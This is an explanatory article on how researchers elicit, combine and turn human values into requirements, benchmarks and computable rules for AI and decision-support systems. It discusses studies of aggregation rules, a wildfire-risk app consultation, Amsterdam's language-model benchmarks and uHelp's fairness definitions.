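Relying on reasons is a weakness because people don't write down everything that matters to them. Someone may mention the landscape but leave out the cost because it seems too obvious, and the method will treat cost as irrelevant to her. Others may give the reason that sounds best. For example, a homeowner worried about the price of his house could write about birds instead. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they model valuing as deliberation and don't try to explain choices that people make by intuition and justify afterwards.

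The researchers tested the methods on pairs of values that the methods ranked differently. Two evaluators who knew the consultation read residents' points and reasons and judged which value in a pair mattered more to each resident. Both evaluators made 269 of the comparisons and agreed on 122 (45%, kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices.

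Using reasons alone did nearly as well as the combined method, so the choices added little that this test could detect. The evaluators had read the reasons, and would naturally favour a method that prioritised those reasons. Nobody asked the residents whether the resulting rankings were right. The study makes a good case for asking people to explain their choices, but it doesn't show that the method identifies their real priorities.

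Some researchers try to infer how people rank values without using their stated reasons. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first uses comparisons, such as which of two actions better promotes safety, to learn what each value means. It then infers from each agent's choices how much weight the agent gives each value. This could suit a route planner, whose users make many choices without explaining them. The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value and chooses rationally, which seems optimistic for residents who fill in one survey about energy.

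### Choosing whom to ask again

When a resident's choices conflict with the reasons she gives for them, the classifier may have mislabeled a reason, and she can correct the label. Or the label may be right, and she may want to reconsider her choice or explain it further. A follow-up question would help in either case, but a municipality can't question everyone, and people tire of answering.

Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the residents whose two rankings, one from their choices and one from their reasons, differ most. They measured this difference with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for each pair of values in opposite orders in the two rankings and 1 for each pair tied in only one of them.

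In the example, the ranking from the resident's choices has cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape, both above self-determination. The ranking from her reasons is based on how often she mentions each value, and it has self-determination tied with nature and landscape, both above cost-effectiveness. The order of cost-effectiveness and self-determination is reversed, which adds 2 to the distance. Each of the other two pairs is tied in only one ranking, which adds 1. The total distance is 4, out of a possible 6 for three values.

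The researchers simulated the follow-up questions with existing labels. They trained the classifier on the reasons given by 10% of the residents, selected another 39 people, added the correct labels for their reasons and retrained it. After five rounds, choosing the people with the largest gaps had worked no better than choosing them at random. It also had no clear advantage over a standard method that picks the comments whose predicted labels are least certain.

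One problem was that the procedure tended to pick people who had written very little. Someone who gives one short reason mentions only one value, so the other four are tied in the ranking inferred from her reasons. Those ties increase its distance from the ranking based on her choices, even if nothing she wrote contradicts those choices. Large distances were also common (the average was 8 out of a possible 20), so having one didn't single anyone out. Counting only the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite order might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

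The simulation measured how much a few answers improved the estimates for other people. It couldn't measure how the questions might help the residents who answer them, such as by letting someone notice that she had misunderstood an option. For now, a municipality with time for 40 follow-up questions could choose the residents at random, which would at least give it an unbiased estimate of how often the software misreads people.

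### Combining individual value systems

Even perfect individual rankings may not add up to a collective one. Suppose three residents rank landscape, independence and cost as follows:

- Anna puts landscape first, then independence, then cost.
- Bram puts independence first, then cost, then landscape.
- Carla puts cost first, then landscape, then independence.

Two of the three prefer landscape to independence, two prefer independence to cost, and two prefer cost to landscape. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites such limits as a reason to doubt that one ranking can represent many people who disagree.

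Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's own. What counts as closest depends on a number p, which the person running the procedure chooses. For the weight of a single value, the rule is:

w* = the w that minimises (Σ |w − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Each wᵢ is one person's weight, w is the proposed collective weight, and |w − wᵢ| is the distance between them. When p is 1, the formula minimises the total distance. As p grows, the largest distances count for more, and when p is infinite, only the largest distance counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the task as ℓp-regression, a known type of fitting problem, so existing tools can solve it for many people and values at once.

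Suppose five people give safety weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

| Rule | Collective weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise the total distance (p = 1) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minimise the squared distances (p = 2) | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Minimise the largest distance (p = ∞) | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.35 |

The first result is the median, the middle of the five weights. The second is the ordinary average, and the third is halfway between the lowest weight and the highest.

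The median suits the first four people, since none of them is more than 0.1 away from it. The fifth person has little influence on it, because the result would be 0.3 whether her weight was 0.4 or 1.0. Minimising the largest distance is much better for her, and it limits how far anyone can be from the result. But it gives safety a weight of 0.55, which is almost twice what anyone else wanted and isn't close to anyone's view.

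*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) connects the first rule with utilitarianism and the last with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off. It recommends minimising the total distance when many people have taken part and the participants represent the population well. It recommends minimising the largest distance for a decision such as replacing steps with ramps, which matters a great deal to a few people and slightly to everyone else. This seems right for ramps, but the rule protects whoever is furthest from the others, who may not be vulnerable. If the fifth weight belonged to a company that sells safety equipment, the rule would protect the company.

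The rule that protects outliers is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the fifth person's real weight is 0.5. If she reports it honestly, the result is 0.35, halfway between 0.2 and 0.5. If she claims 0.8, the result is the 0.5 she wanted. Only the lowest and highest weights count, so adding a thousand honest people with weights between 0.2 and 0.5 would change nothing. Someone at the other end could respond by claiming 0, and once people on both sides exaggerate as far as they can, to 0 and 1, the result will be 0.5 whatever anyone believes. Under the median, her exaggeration has no effect, since both 0.5 and 0.8 are above the middle weight.

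False reports can also be accidental, since a classifier that misreads one comment can produce an extreme weight for someone who holds no extreme view. With an F1 score of 0.64, the classifier will misread many comments, so a municipality that wants to protect outliers should first check by hand that they really are outliers.

Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest using an intermediate p when poorer residents are under-represented. In Paris, for instance, only about 6.5% of residents voted in the 2023 participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money, and studies have found that low turnout benefits the wealthy. But raising p gives more influence to people with unusual weights, whatever their income. If the poorer residents who took part held ordinary views, raising p could even reduce their influence. Counting each poorer participant more heavily, as pollsters do with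 under-represented groups, would address the problem more directly.

The choice of p is a moral one, and it can affect the outcome. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) found in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* that different ethical principles produced different consensus value systems from the same data. An official could try several values of p, pick the most convenient result and call it the citizens' consensus, all without altering any answers. The council should therefore choose p publicly before anyone computes the result.

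People may also mean different things by the same value. Lera-Leri and colleagues' method can combine people's understandings of a value as well as the weights they give it. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that this fails when the understandings are opposed. Some people link security to gun control and others to owning a gun, so a compromise between them could describe a value that nobody holds. They suggest splitting security into public security and personal security. This changes the list, so someone has to estimate everyone's priorities again.

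Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest comparing the decisions that value systems lead to instead of the systems themselves. If a weight of 0.3 and a weight of 0.55 would both lead the council to build the same turbine, there is little point in arguing over the difference. The idea is promising because people are affected by the decision, but the researchers have not yet developed it into a method. As an alternative to aggregation, they describe citizens' panels that work out a shared value system through discussion. A panel may reach a compromise that its members accept, though its conclusions depend on who attends and who talks the most.

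### Learning several value systems instead of one

A single consensus can hide the camps people fall into. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes AI systems trained to follow average human preferences for obscuring legitimate differences between groups in this way. In the example of the five safety weights, it would be more informative to report that four people are at about 0.25 and one is at 0.9.

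*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, February 2026) presents a way to find such groups automatically. The software learns one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of weights for each group. It learns these from people who compare two courses of action, saying which better serves a particular value and which they prefer overall. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match their preferences, then adjusts the weights and meanings to fit the new groups. It repeats these steps while also learning how an agent should behave on behalf of each group.

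The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two artificial settings. In one, firefighters had to balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives no matter what. In the other, a car had to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

| | Firefighters | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
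| Groups the method found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences the groups' value systems reproduced | 97% | 91% |
| The same figure for an existing method | 92% | 89% |

Four to six groups were therefore enough to reproduce most of the preferences of 28 simulated people with 14 different value systems. But some groups barely differed, and in the firefighter setting the two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons on average. The software sometimes found two groups whose value systems led to the same behaviour, so a council shouldn't assume that every group the software finds is a real political camp.

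Applying this to residents would be difficult. The software started with 100 overall comparisons from each simulated person and another 100 for each value, then collected more, which is far too many for a survey. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that practical uses would need fewer questions and more consistent results across runs. They tested an earlier version on real data, but only for one-off decisions. They also assume that a society nearly agrees on what each value means. That may hold within a profession such as medicine, but the five students who read the energy comments could hardly agree on which values were present.

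In another proposal, *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), software agents form groups and agree on a value system for each group, without a central system that combines everyone's value systems.

Separate value systems are most useful where people can receive different treatment. A chatbot could give detailed warnings to users who put safety first and shorter answers to those who care more about speed. But a council choosing whether to build a turbine on the dike has to make one decision for all its residents. Knowing that they form two camps would help it see who stands to lose and perhaps offer them something in return, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each camp.

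### Weights that change with the context

One person's priorities can also differ from one situation to the next. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, give the example of privacy and efficiency, whose relative importance may change with the context even when the options stay the same. They propose a model in which each value keeps its meaning but its weight depends on the situation. The score of option e in context c is:

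A(c, e) = Σ wᵥ(c) × Gᵥ(e)

Gᵥ(e) measures how well the option serves value v, and wᵥ(c) is the person's weight for that value in that context. The weights in each context add up to 1. Take a driver who chooses between a motorway, which scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.3 for ecology, and a country road, which scores 0.5 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

| Context | Weight on efficiency | Weight on ecology | Motorway | Country road |
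| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business trip | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Leisure trip | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

A route planner with one fixed set of weights for this driver would recommend the wrong road on one of the two trips.

Letting the weights vary creates the opposite risk, that the software will find meaningless differences. If the context includes the time of day, the software might learn different weights for 9:00 and 9:01. The researchers suggest limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights and making it easy for people to understand how each context changes them. They had not yet built or tested the system when they published the proposal.

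It would also need more evidence about each person. A planner with data on ten of the driver's business trips and one of her holidays has very little evidence of her holiday priorities. The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided their 100 points only once, so the consultation can't show whether the same people would put the landscape first in a year when they couldn't afford to heat their homes.

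## Turning a value list into requirements, model tests and agent rules

A council may know which values matter to its residents, and roughly how they rank them, and still be unable to tell a programmer what to build. Nobody can tell from the word "privacy" what should happen when a resident presses the upload button. Someone has to translate the value into something a team can build, measure or run, and the translation can leave out part of what residents meant.

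A team designing a new system can turn values into requirements. An organisation buying a language model can turn its values into tests and compare the models on offer. Researchers who build software agents write a value as a formula or rule that the agent applies by itself. A designer may notice that a requirement doesn't capture the value, and an official can overrule a test score, but an agent will follow a bad formula for as long as it runs.

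### From a value to a requirement

Ibo van de Poel describes the path from a value to a requirement as a three-level value hierarchy. Values are at the top, norms that prescribe or restrict what people do are in the middle, and design requirements that an engineer can check are at the bottom. A norm can be an aim, such as keeping false accusations rare, or a limit, such as never stopping a payment without a hearing.

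| Level | Example for the welfare-fraud algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Fairness |
| Norm | Nobody should lose a benefit over a suspicion they have had no chance to answer |
| Design requirements | The software records the reasons for each suspicion in plain language; payments continue until a civil servant has heard the claimant |

Designers can read the hierarchy of values and requirements in both directions. Going down, they decide what a value such as fairness requires in this setting, which the word alone doesn't specify. Going up, they ask why each requirement exists. If nobody can connect a requirement to a value, it may be left over from an old plan.

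Each step down the hierarchy is a judgement rather than a deduction. Another team could start from fairness, decide that all claimants should face the same risk threshold, and write requirements that don't mention hearings. A requirement can also fall short of its norm. "Your file matched a risk profile" meets a requirement to give a reason in plain language, but it gives the claimant nothing specific to answer. Writing the hierarchy down doesn't prevent either problem, but claimants who are shown it can see the choices and dispute them.

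### Requirements for a wildfire app

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) consulted residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed smartphone app. Residents would photograph the outside of their homes, and the app would combine the pictures with satellite images, weather data and fire records to estimate each property's wildfire risk as a score. It would also explain the score and suggest precautions such as trimming shrubs. The consultation ran from December 2025 to March 2026, before anyone had trained a model. Participants saw eight sketched screens with an invented risk score of 72 out of 100, give or take 10 points.

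This timing is the study's main strength. Once a team has chosen its data and trained its model, residents can still get a confusing label changed, but changing what the app collects is much harder.

Thirty residents completed the survey. Seven did so during a 90-minute online town hall, where they also discussed the app, and the other 23 watched a recording of the presentation. The researchers particularly encouraged people from Pacific Palisades, Altadena and Pasadena to take part, because the fires of January 2025 had destroyed buildings there. Three people from Pasadena responded, and nobody from the other two places did. Twenty-five of the 30 respondents had never had to evacuate because of a wildfire or had property damaged by one. People who have lost a house might well have raised other values.

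Hosseini and colleagues organised the results in an "AI Value Map" with nine value dimensions:

- preparedness framing (presenting the app as help with preparation, not as an alarm)
- resident decision authority
- explainability and result interpretation
- workflow guidance and input quality
- dynamic risk context (changing conditions such as wind)
- ongoing use and return value
- fairness across neighbourhoods
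- trust, transparency and insurance tension
- privacy boundaries

Not all of these are values in the sense of ideals that people hold. Clear instructions for taking photographs are a means to an accurate score. "Ongoing use and return value" concerns what brings residents back to the app. Some participants wanted to track their risk over time, but repeat visits seem more like a goal of whoever runs the app.

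For each dimension, the Map lists the findings, one or more design requirements, and what may happen if the team ignores them. The privacy row shows how findings become requirements.

| Step | Privacy in the wildfire study |
| --- | --- |
| What participants contributed | 18 of the 28 who answered the question (64.3%) selected privacy or data security, the most common concern; 11 selected the use of their photographs; one person wrote "Maybe selling my info to insurance companies" |
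| How the researchers interpreted it | Residents need visible limits on what happens to their data |
| Design requirements | Explain before the upload how the app uses, stores and deletes photographs and results; let residents view and permanently delete them; share nothing with a third party without separate, explicit consent |
| Possible consequences of leaving these out | Residents may not upload photographs, may feel they have lost control and may trust the app less |

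The interpretation in the second row serves as what van de Poel calls a norm, although the Map has no column for norms. A column would have been useful, because a different interpretation at this step would have led to a different app. If the norm were "collect as little as possible", for instance, the team might look for a way to analyse photographs on the phone without uploading them.

The requirements also don't fully address the remark about insurers. Under the Map, the app stays disconnected from insurers by default, but residents can export their own records. An insurer could then require those records before renewing a policy. The resident would have to hand them over or look for another insurer, even though the app met every privacy requirement. One participant already hoped to use the app to keep the house in a condition that insurers like. A design team can't solve this problem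 alone, because it depends on what the law lets insurers ask for. The researchers leave relations with insurers to later work on governance.

Town hall participants wanted the assessment to take account of nearby conditions, including badly maintained properties and vacant lots. The researchers put this under fairness, and the corresponding requirement is to explain which neighbourhood conditions affect the score. But information about a neighbour's dry hedge is also information about the neighbour, who may never have heard of the app. The privacy requirements protect the person who uploads the photographs, while the neighbour, an indirect stakeholder, has no way to delete the information.

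The last row of the table justifies privacy mainly by its effect on whether residents will use and trust the app. If a later trial found that people upload their photographs whatever the privacy notice says, much of that justification would disappear, even though residents would have the same claim to privacy. A team would be less likely to drop the requirement if it had written "for the sake of privacy" next to it.

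The first author coded the comments and discussions, and the research team, not the residents, then drafted the requirements. The team plans to refine them with residents later and has not tested them in a working system. The Map makes it easier for residents to check the requirements, because they can follow a line from a remark to a design decision and say where it goes wrong. There is no app for residents to use yet, so the Map can't yet show that they are better off.

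### Amsterdam's tests for language models

An organisation that buys a language model has little say in how the developer builds it, but can choose which model to buy. The City of Amsterdam wanted to make that choice according to its own values. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of tests and a public overview called "Grip on LLMs".

The city invited nine of its own experts to an advisory board, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. Seven answered a questionnaire in which they first said in their own words which values matter when a government uses language models, then rated ten given values from 1 to 5. Six of the seven gave inclusion the top score and five gave it to factuality, while cost averaged 3.7.

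Honesty, which was not among the ten, came up when the board discussed what factuality meant in practice. Members said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. The researchers therefore made honesty a separate dimension. It covers whether the model acknowledges what it can't or shouldn't answer, while factuality covers whether an answer is correct. A survey alone would not have revealed this distinction, because someone who rates factuality 5 out of 5 could mean either.

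The researchers also interviewed 18 people across the city organisation about how they choose models. Even technical staff had trouble interpreting the scores on existing leaderboards. Some said raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another was about as good in practice and fitted other values better. The overview therefore shows quality on a five-point scale.

The researchers also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, asking questions similar to the board's. The users cared most about quality and factuality, by a large margin, and much less than the board about sustainability and inclusion. Samson and colleagues suggest that users concentrate on finishing their tasks and may not yet know about the wider risks, which is possible, but they didn't investigate it. The difference may also come from the make-up of the board, which included a sustainability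 officer whose job covers energy use. The researchers used the survey mainly to confirm that nothing important was missing, so the board's seven experts had more influence on the priorities than the 429 users did. Honesty wasn't on the board's questionnaire, so the users may not have been able to rate it. The study didn't survey the residents who receive the letters that civil servants write with the chatbot.

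The six dimensions of the final framework are energy consumption, social bias, factuality, honesty, transparency about training data, and cost. The researchers also tested how well models simplify and summarise texts. The board had also rated safety, but the tests don't cover it.

### How inclusion became a bias score

In discussing inclusion, board members said that a model should respond consistently whatever a person's gender, religion, origin or other protected characteristics. The researchers turned this into two tests. They scored the model on age and disability using ambiguous questions, to see whether it falls back on stereotypes, and on gender and country of origin using simulated hiring decisions.

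Religion, which the board had named, has no score. The overview covers only a few of the sixteen protected grounds that Amsterdam recognises, which include postal code and social class. The hiring setting also doesn't match what civil servants mostly want the chatbot to do, which is draft and summarise texts. Samson and colleagues leave open whether a good score on such a test leads to fairer decisions about, say, benefits.

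The hiring test measures the gap between groups in how often the model decides in their favour. A gap of 0.23 could mean, for example, that it hires 60% of the men and 37% of the women. Google's Gemma 3 27B had this gap for gender when the prompts were framed around gender, and no gap when they used names. The overview gives the average of the two, 0.12, which doesn't represent either result. A model that recommended every applicant would also score zero, even though it wouldn't help an employer choose between them.

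The city also wants its letters to be readable for people with limited literacy, which is another part of inclusion. The overview treats this as a use case, text simplification, rather than as part of a value, so an official who looks only at the bias icons would not see it.

### Trade-offs between the models

The researchers tested 31 models, and none was best on every dimension. Better models generally cost more and, where the researchers could measure it, used more energy. Paying more didn't reliably buy less bias. Five of the models illustrate the choices:

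| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Bias by origin (lower is better) | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Energy per 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | $0.87 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.09 | $1.55 | Unknown |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.04 | $0.15 | 12 Wh |
| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.00 | $0.68 | 57 Wh |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.02 | $0.08 | 6 Wh |

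The weights from a consultation would help here. Suppose an official cares only about factuality and honesty and takes the scores at face value. GPT-5 scores 0.03 higher than GPT-4o on factuality and 0.29 lower on honesty, so the official should prefer GPT-5 only if factuality gets more than about 91% of the weight. Mistral Small looks like a sensible compromise for most purposes, though an organisation that requires published training data would have to consider Apertus instead.

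Energy consumption was one of the board's two highest priorities, but the researchers couldn't measure it for the commercial models because the providers don't disclose enough about their hardware. A question mark in a table is easy to overlook and may count against a model less than a bad score would. The energy figures also cover only running a model, not training it.

The honesty test consists of 530 Dutch prompts that a model can't or shouldn't simply answer. Some ask for recent information or rest on a false premise. One asks who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although the country had never had one. Apertus 70B named Dries van Agt, a man, and only later corrected itself, so its answer counted as dishonest. Three language models judge the answers, and the researchers checked this procedure against human judgements.

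GPT-5's honesty score of 0.14 means it acknowledged its limits in about one case in seven. Samson and colleagues call this the lowest score of all the models, but their detailed results include four lower ones, all from smaller models. They are right that civil servants will get used to trusting a model that is usually correct, so if it rarely admits ignorance, it could be riskier than a weaker, more cautious one.

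However, the researchers ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed and added no instructions. A city would normally instruct its chatbot to say when it doesn't know something, and GPT-5 might then do much better. No model acknowledged its limits in more than 12% of the prompts about narrow specialist subjects. The models may all be overconfident on these subjects, or the test may require them to decline questions they could answer.

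The five-point scale brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve. GPT-4o scores three out of five for honesty, which looks acceptable, although it failed to acknowledge its limits in more than half of the cases. The researchers warn that benchmark scores are only proxies for values, and recommend using the overview to shortlist models and then testing them on the actual task. The commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method will stay useful for longer than the scores.

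Amsterdam already has a chatbot in service, so this study is closer to practice than the wildfire study. But Samson and colleagues don't report whether anyone chose a different model because of the overview, or whether civil servants or residents were better served afterwards. The city could find out fairly easily by giving some departments a model chosen with the overview and others the model they would have bought anyway, then comparing the errors in their letters.

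### Asking people and models to rate the same values

While Amsterdam tests what models do, *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) asks people and models to rate values and compares their answers. It starts from 56 general values in Schwartz's theory, such as "creativity" and "national security", and supplies the context through four scenarios, set in healthcare, education, collaborative writing and the public sector.

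In the revised version of the study, 112 people from seven countries each read one scenario and rated how far an AI assistant should align with each value, from −2 to 2, or marked the value as irrelevant. Four people rated each combination of scenario and country. Five models rated the same values, and the researchers averaged each model's answers over eight wordings of each question. They reduced all ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score for how well the model matched the people.

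DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 0.529, and GPT-4o mini the lowest, 0.405. Every model had its lowest score for India, between 0.235 and 0.345. One difference between people and models was national security, which people often endorsed and the models' answers largely rejected.

An F1 score can be low even when most answers match, so these scores may not show the serious misalignment that Shen and colleagues see in them. They coded "disagree" as 1, which suggests that the score measures how well a model identifies the values people reject. Suppose people reject 5 of the 56 values, and a model rejects the same 5 and 10 others. The two agree on 46 values, or 82%, but the F1 score is 0.5. A country whose participants approve of nearly everything would score low for this reason alone.

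People and models may also have answered slightly different questions. In one sample prompt, the model must suppose that it comes from the United States and say how strongly it agrees with each value. It is therefore answering as an imagined American, whereas the participants considered what an AI assistant should uphold.

A model's ratings can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, by Tang, Pan and colleagues, found that models' value rankings are not stable across prompting strategies. Averaging over eight wordings gives a steadier number but hides this variation, and users type only one wording. *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Ren and colleagues, has people and models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places. Neither can endorse everything, so the result shows priorities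 as well as approval.

The participants' comments are more useful to a designer than the scores. When asked which values AI should uphold, they mentioned fairness, trustworthiness, accuracy, transparency and privacy, and 28 people wanted AI to remain subordinate to humans. Accuracy, transparency and privacy are not among the 56 values, so the comparison could not show whether the models respected them. With a scenario, people can see where to apply a general list, but the list still lacks the same values. Participants also had to consider wealth, religious devotion and an exciting life, which many called irrelevant to AI.

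Shen and colleagues offer their method as a way to find possible misalignments before a system goes into use. They did not test any system in use, and their study gives no evidence that a model with a higher score serves people better. A hospital can act on a finding that a model invents dosages, but it can do little with a finding that the model undervalues national security.

### Values that a machine can compute

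A software agent that has to respect fairness without human supervision needs a definition of fairness it can check. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that starts with an abstract value and branches into more specific meanings. Each branch can end in a property, a statement about the world that software can test automatically.

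Osman and d'Inverno use the example of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party, within one's social network. Fairness emerged as an important value in design meetings with potential users. A community of single mothers understood it as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer any. Osman and d'Inverno propose two properties for this understanding of fairness. One compares the number of times a member asked for help with the number of times she offered it, and the other replaces offers with the number of times someone chose her to help, since not every offer is accepted.

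When the designers later spoke to a community that supports older people, this meaning turned out to be wrong. Many older people only ask for help, and the volunteers don't mind. To them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among those who help. The designers added this as a second branch under fairness.

A small invented community shows how much depends on the choice of property.

| Member | Requests | Offers | Times chosen | At least as many offers as requests? | Chosen at least as often as she or he asked? |
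| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sara | 4 | 6 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Nina | 5 | 7 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Mr Bakker, aged 82 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Sara is fair by one measure and unfair by the other, although both are supposed to express balanced give and take. Mr Bakker fails both measures, but under the second community's meaning he has done nothing wrong. The problem under that meaning is that Nina has helped three times as often as Sara.

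Counting offers is also easy to exploit. A member could offer help at times when she knows nobody will need it, and the software would rate her as generous. Counting the times people were chosen avoids this, but if one person answers each request, a rule that everybody must help more often than they ask is impossible to satisfy. Members can't be chosen more often in total than they ask, so one member can help more than she asks only if another helps less than he asks.

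Small errors in a definition matter more once software applies it. Osman and d'Inverno, when explaining the two properties, describe the ratio of requests to offers as greater than 1, which would make members fair if they asked for more than they offered. This is clearly a slip, since they state the opposite elsewhere. A human reader easily corrects it, but an agent applying the definition as written would reward the wrong members.

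Each value in the taxonomy can also have an importance score, which in the example runs from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Osman and d'Inverno require a general value's score to be some kind of average of the scores of the meanings below it, and use the simple average in their example. If balanced give and take has a score of 0.8 and balanced workload 0.2, fairness gets 0.5. Averaging keeps the scores consistent, but it can misdescribe a community that rejects one meaning because it cares about another. If the volunteers for older people gave balanced give and take −0.9 and balanced workload 0.9, fairness would get 0, as if they didn't care about fairness. Giving that community its own taxonomy, without the meaning it rejects, would avoid this.

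The taxonomy keeps the abstract value and its local meanings in one place. Members who dislike a property can see which meaning of fairness it stands for and propose another, which they couldn't do if the formula were only in the code. uHelp is an app that people can download, but Osman and d'Inverno use it to illustrate their definitions and don't measure whether the taxonomy led to fairer treatment of its members.

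### Choosing rules for the values they promote

A community can also use a computable value to choose its rules. In research on software agents, a norm is a rule about what members may, must or must not do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to select norms by the values they promote.

Montes and Sierra judge a norm by the outcomes it allows. In the mutual-aid example, the designers might compare two norms. One makes members wait if they have asked for more help than they have offered, and the other sends each request first to whoever has helped least. The designers could simulate a year under each norm and measure how well the result satisfies the chosen property. The first norm would probably do better on balanced give and take, and the second on balanced workload. Depending on the property chosen, either could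 be reported as the norm that best promotes fairness, so readers would need to see the property as well as the name of the value.

Serramia and colleagues start from values ranked by importance and a collection of possible norms, and look for the set of norms that best fits the ranking. Norms have to be chosen together, because two that are each good for privacy may contradict each other or make a third pointless. If the values are ranked but not weighted, somebody still has to decide between a set of norms that promotes the most important value and one that promotes the next three.

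Both approaches depend on someone's judgement of what a norm will do. A simulation assumes how members will behave, but real members may stop using an app that makes them wait. Designers would have to check the rules again once people live under them. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that existing methods for revising norms often consider only whether people comply and whether the norm is effective, not whether it still fits their values. People may comply with a norm because they agree with it or because they fear the penalty.

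Ajmeri and colleagues want systems to monitor the fit between norms and values continuously, and to treat repeated violations and complaints as signs that a norm may need revision. Their paper is a research agenda, and they haven't built such a system. They also want people to reconsider their own values when these keep clashing with the norms. A person may well learn something from such a clash, but the idea would be dangerous if a ministry used it to change claimants' minds about privacy instead of changing its software. The researchers do say that asking people to reconsider their values must not undermine their autonomy.

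### Learning from examples what a value means

Writing properties by hand is slow, and the writer may get them wrong. The method in the 2026 study of agents' value systems starts from a given list of values and learns what each one means from comparisons, such as which of two routes is safer. It expresses each meaning as a function that scores how well a course of action serves the value.

A common way to learn such a function is to look for scores S that make people's answers likely:

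P(A is judged safer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(S(B) − S(A)))

If route A has a safety score of 2 and route B a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will judge A safer. The software adjusts the scores to best fit the collected answers. This lets it capture a meaning that people recognise but would struggle to write down, such as what makes a junction feel dangerous.

Watching what people do, without asking about a particular value, is less reliable because many scoring functions can explain the same behaviour. This is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. It gets worse when two values usually favour the same choice. If the shortest route usually also uses the least fuel, a driver's choices barely show which of the two she cares about.

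A learned score is also harder to dispute than a written property. The volunteers for older people could read "offers at least match requests" and object to it at once. If the software had learned fairness from hundreds of comparisons made by the single mothers, the volunteers would see only that Mr Bakker had a low score. They could supply their own comparisons, but they would first have to suspect that the software had learned the wrong meaning of fairness.

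The researchers tested their method on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a simulation inspired by Shanghai's road network. In a simulation, they know which values drive the behaviour and can check whether the software recovers them. They can't do this with real residents, whose values aren't known in advance. The tests also can't show that an agent with learned values would serve residents better than one whose designers had simply asked them what they wanted.
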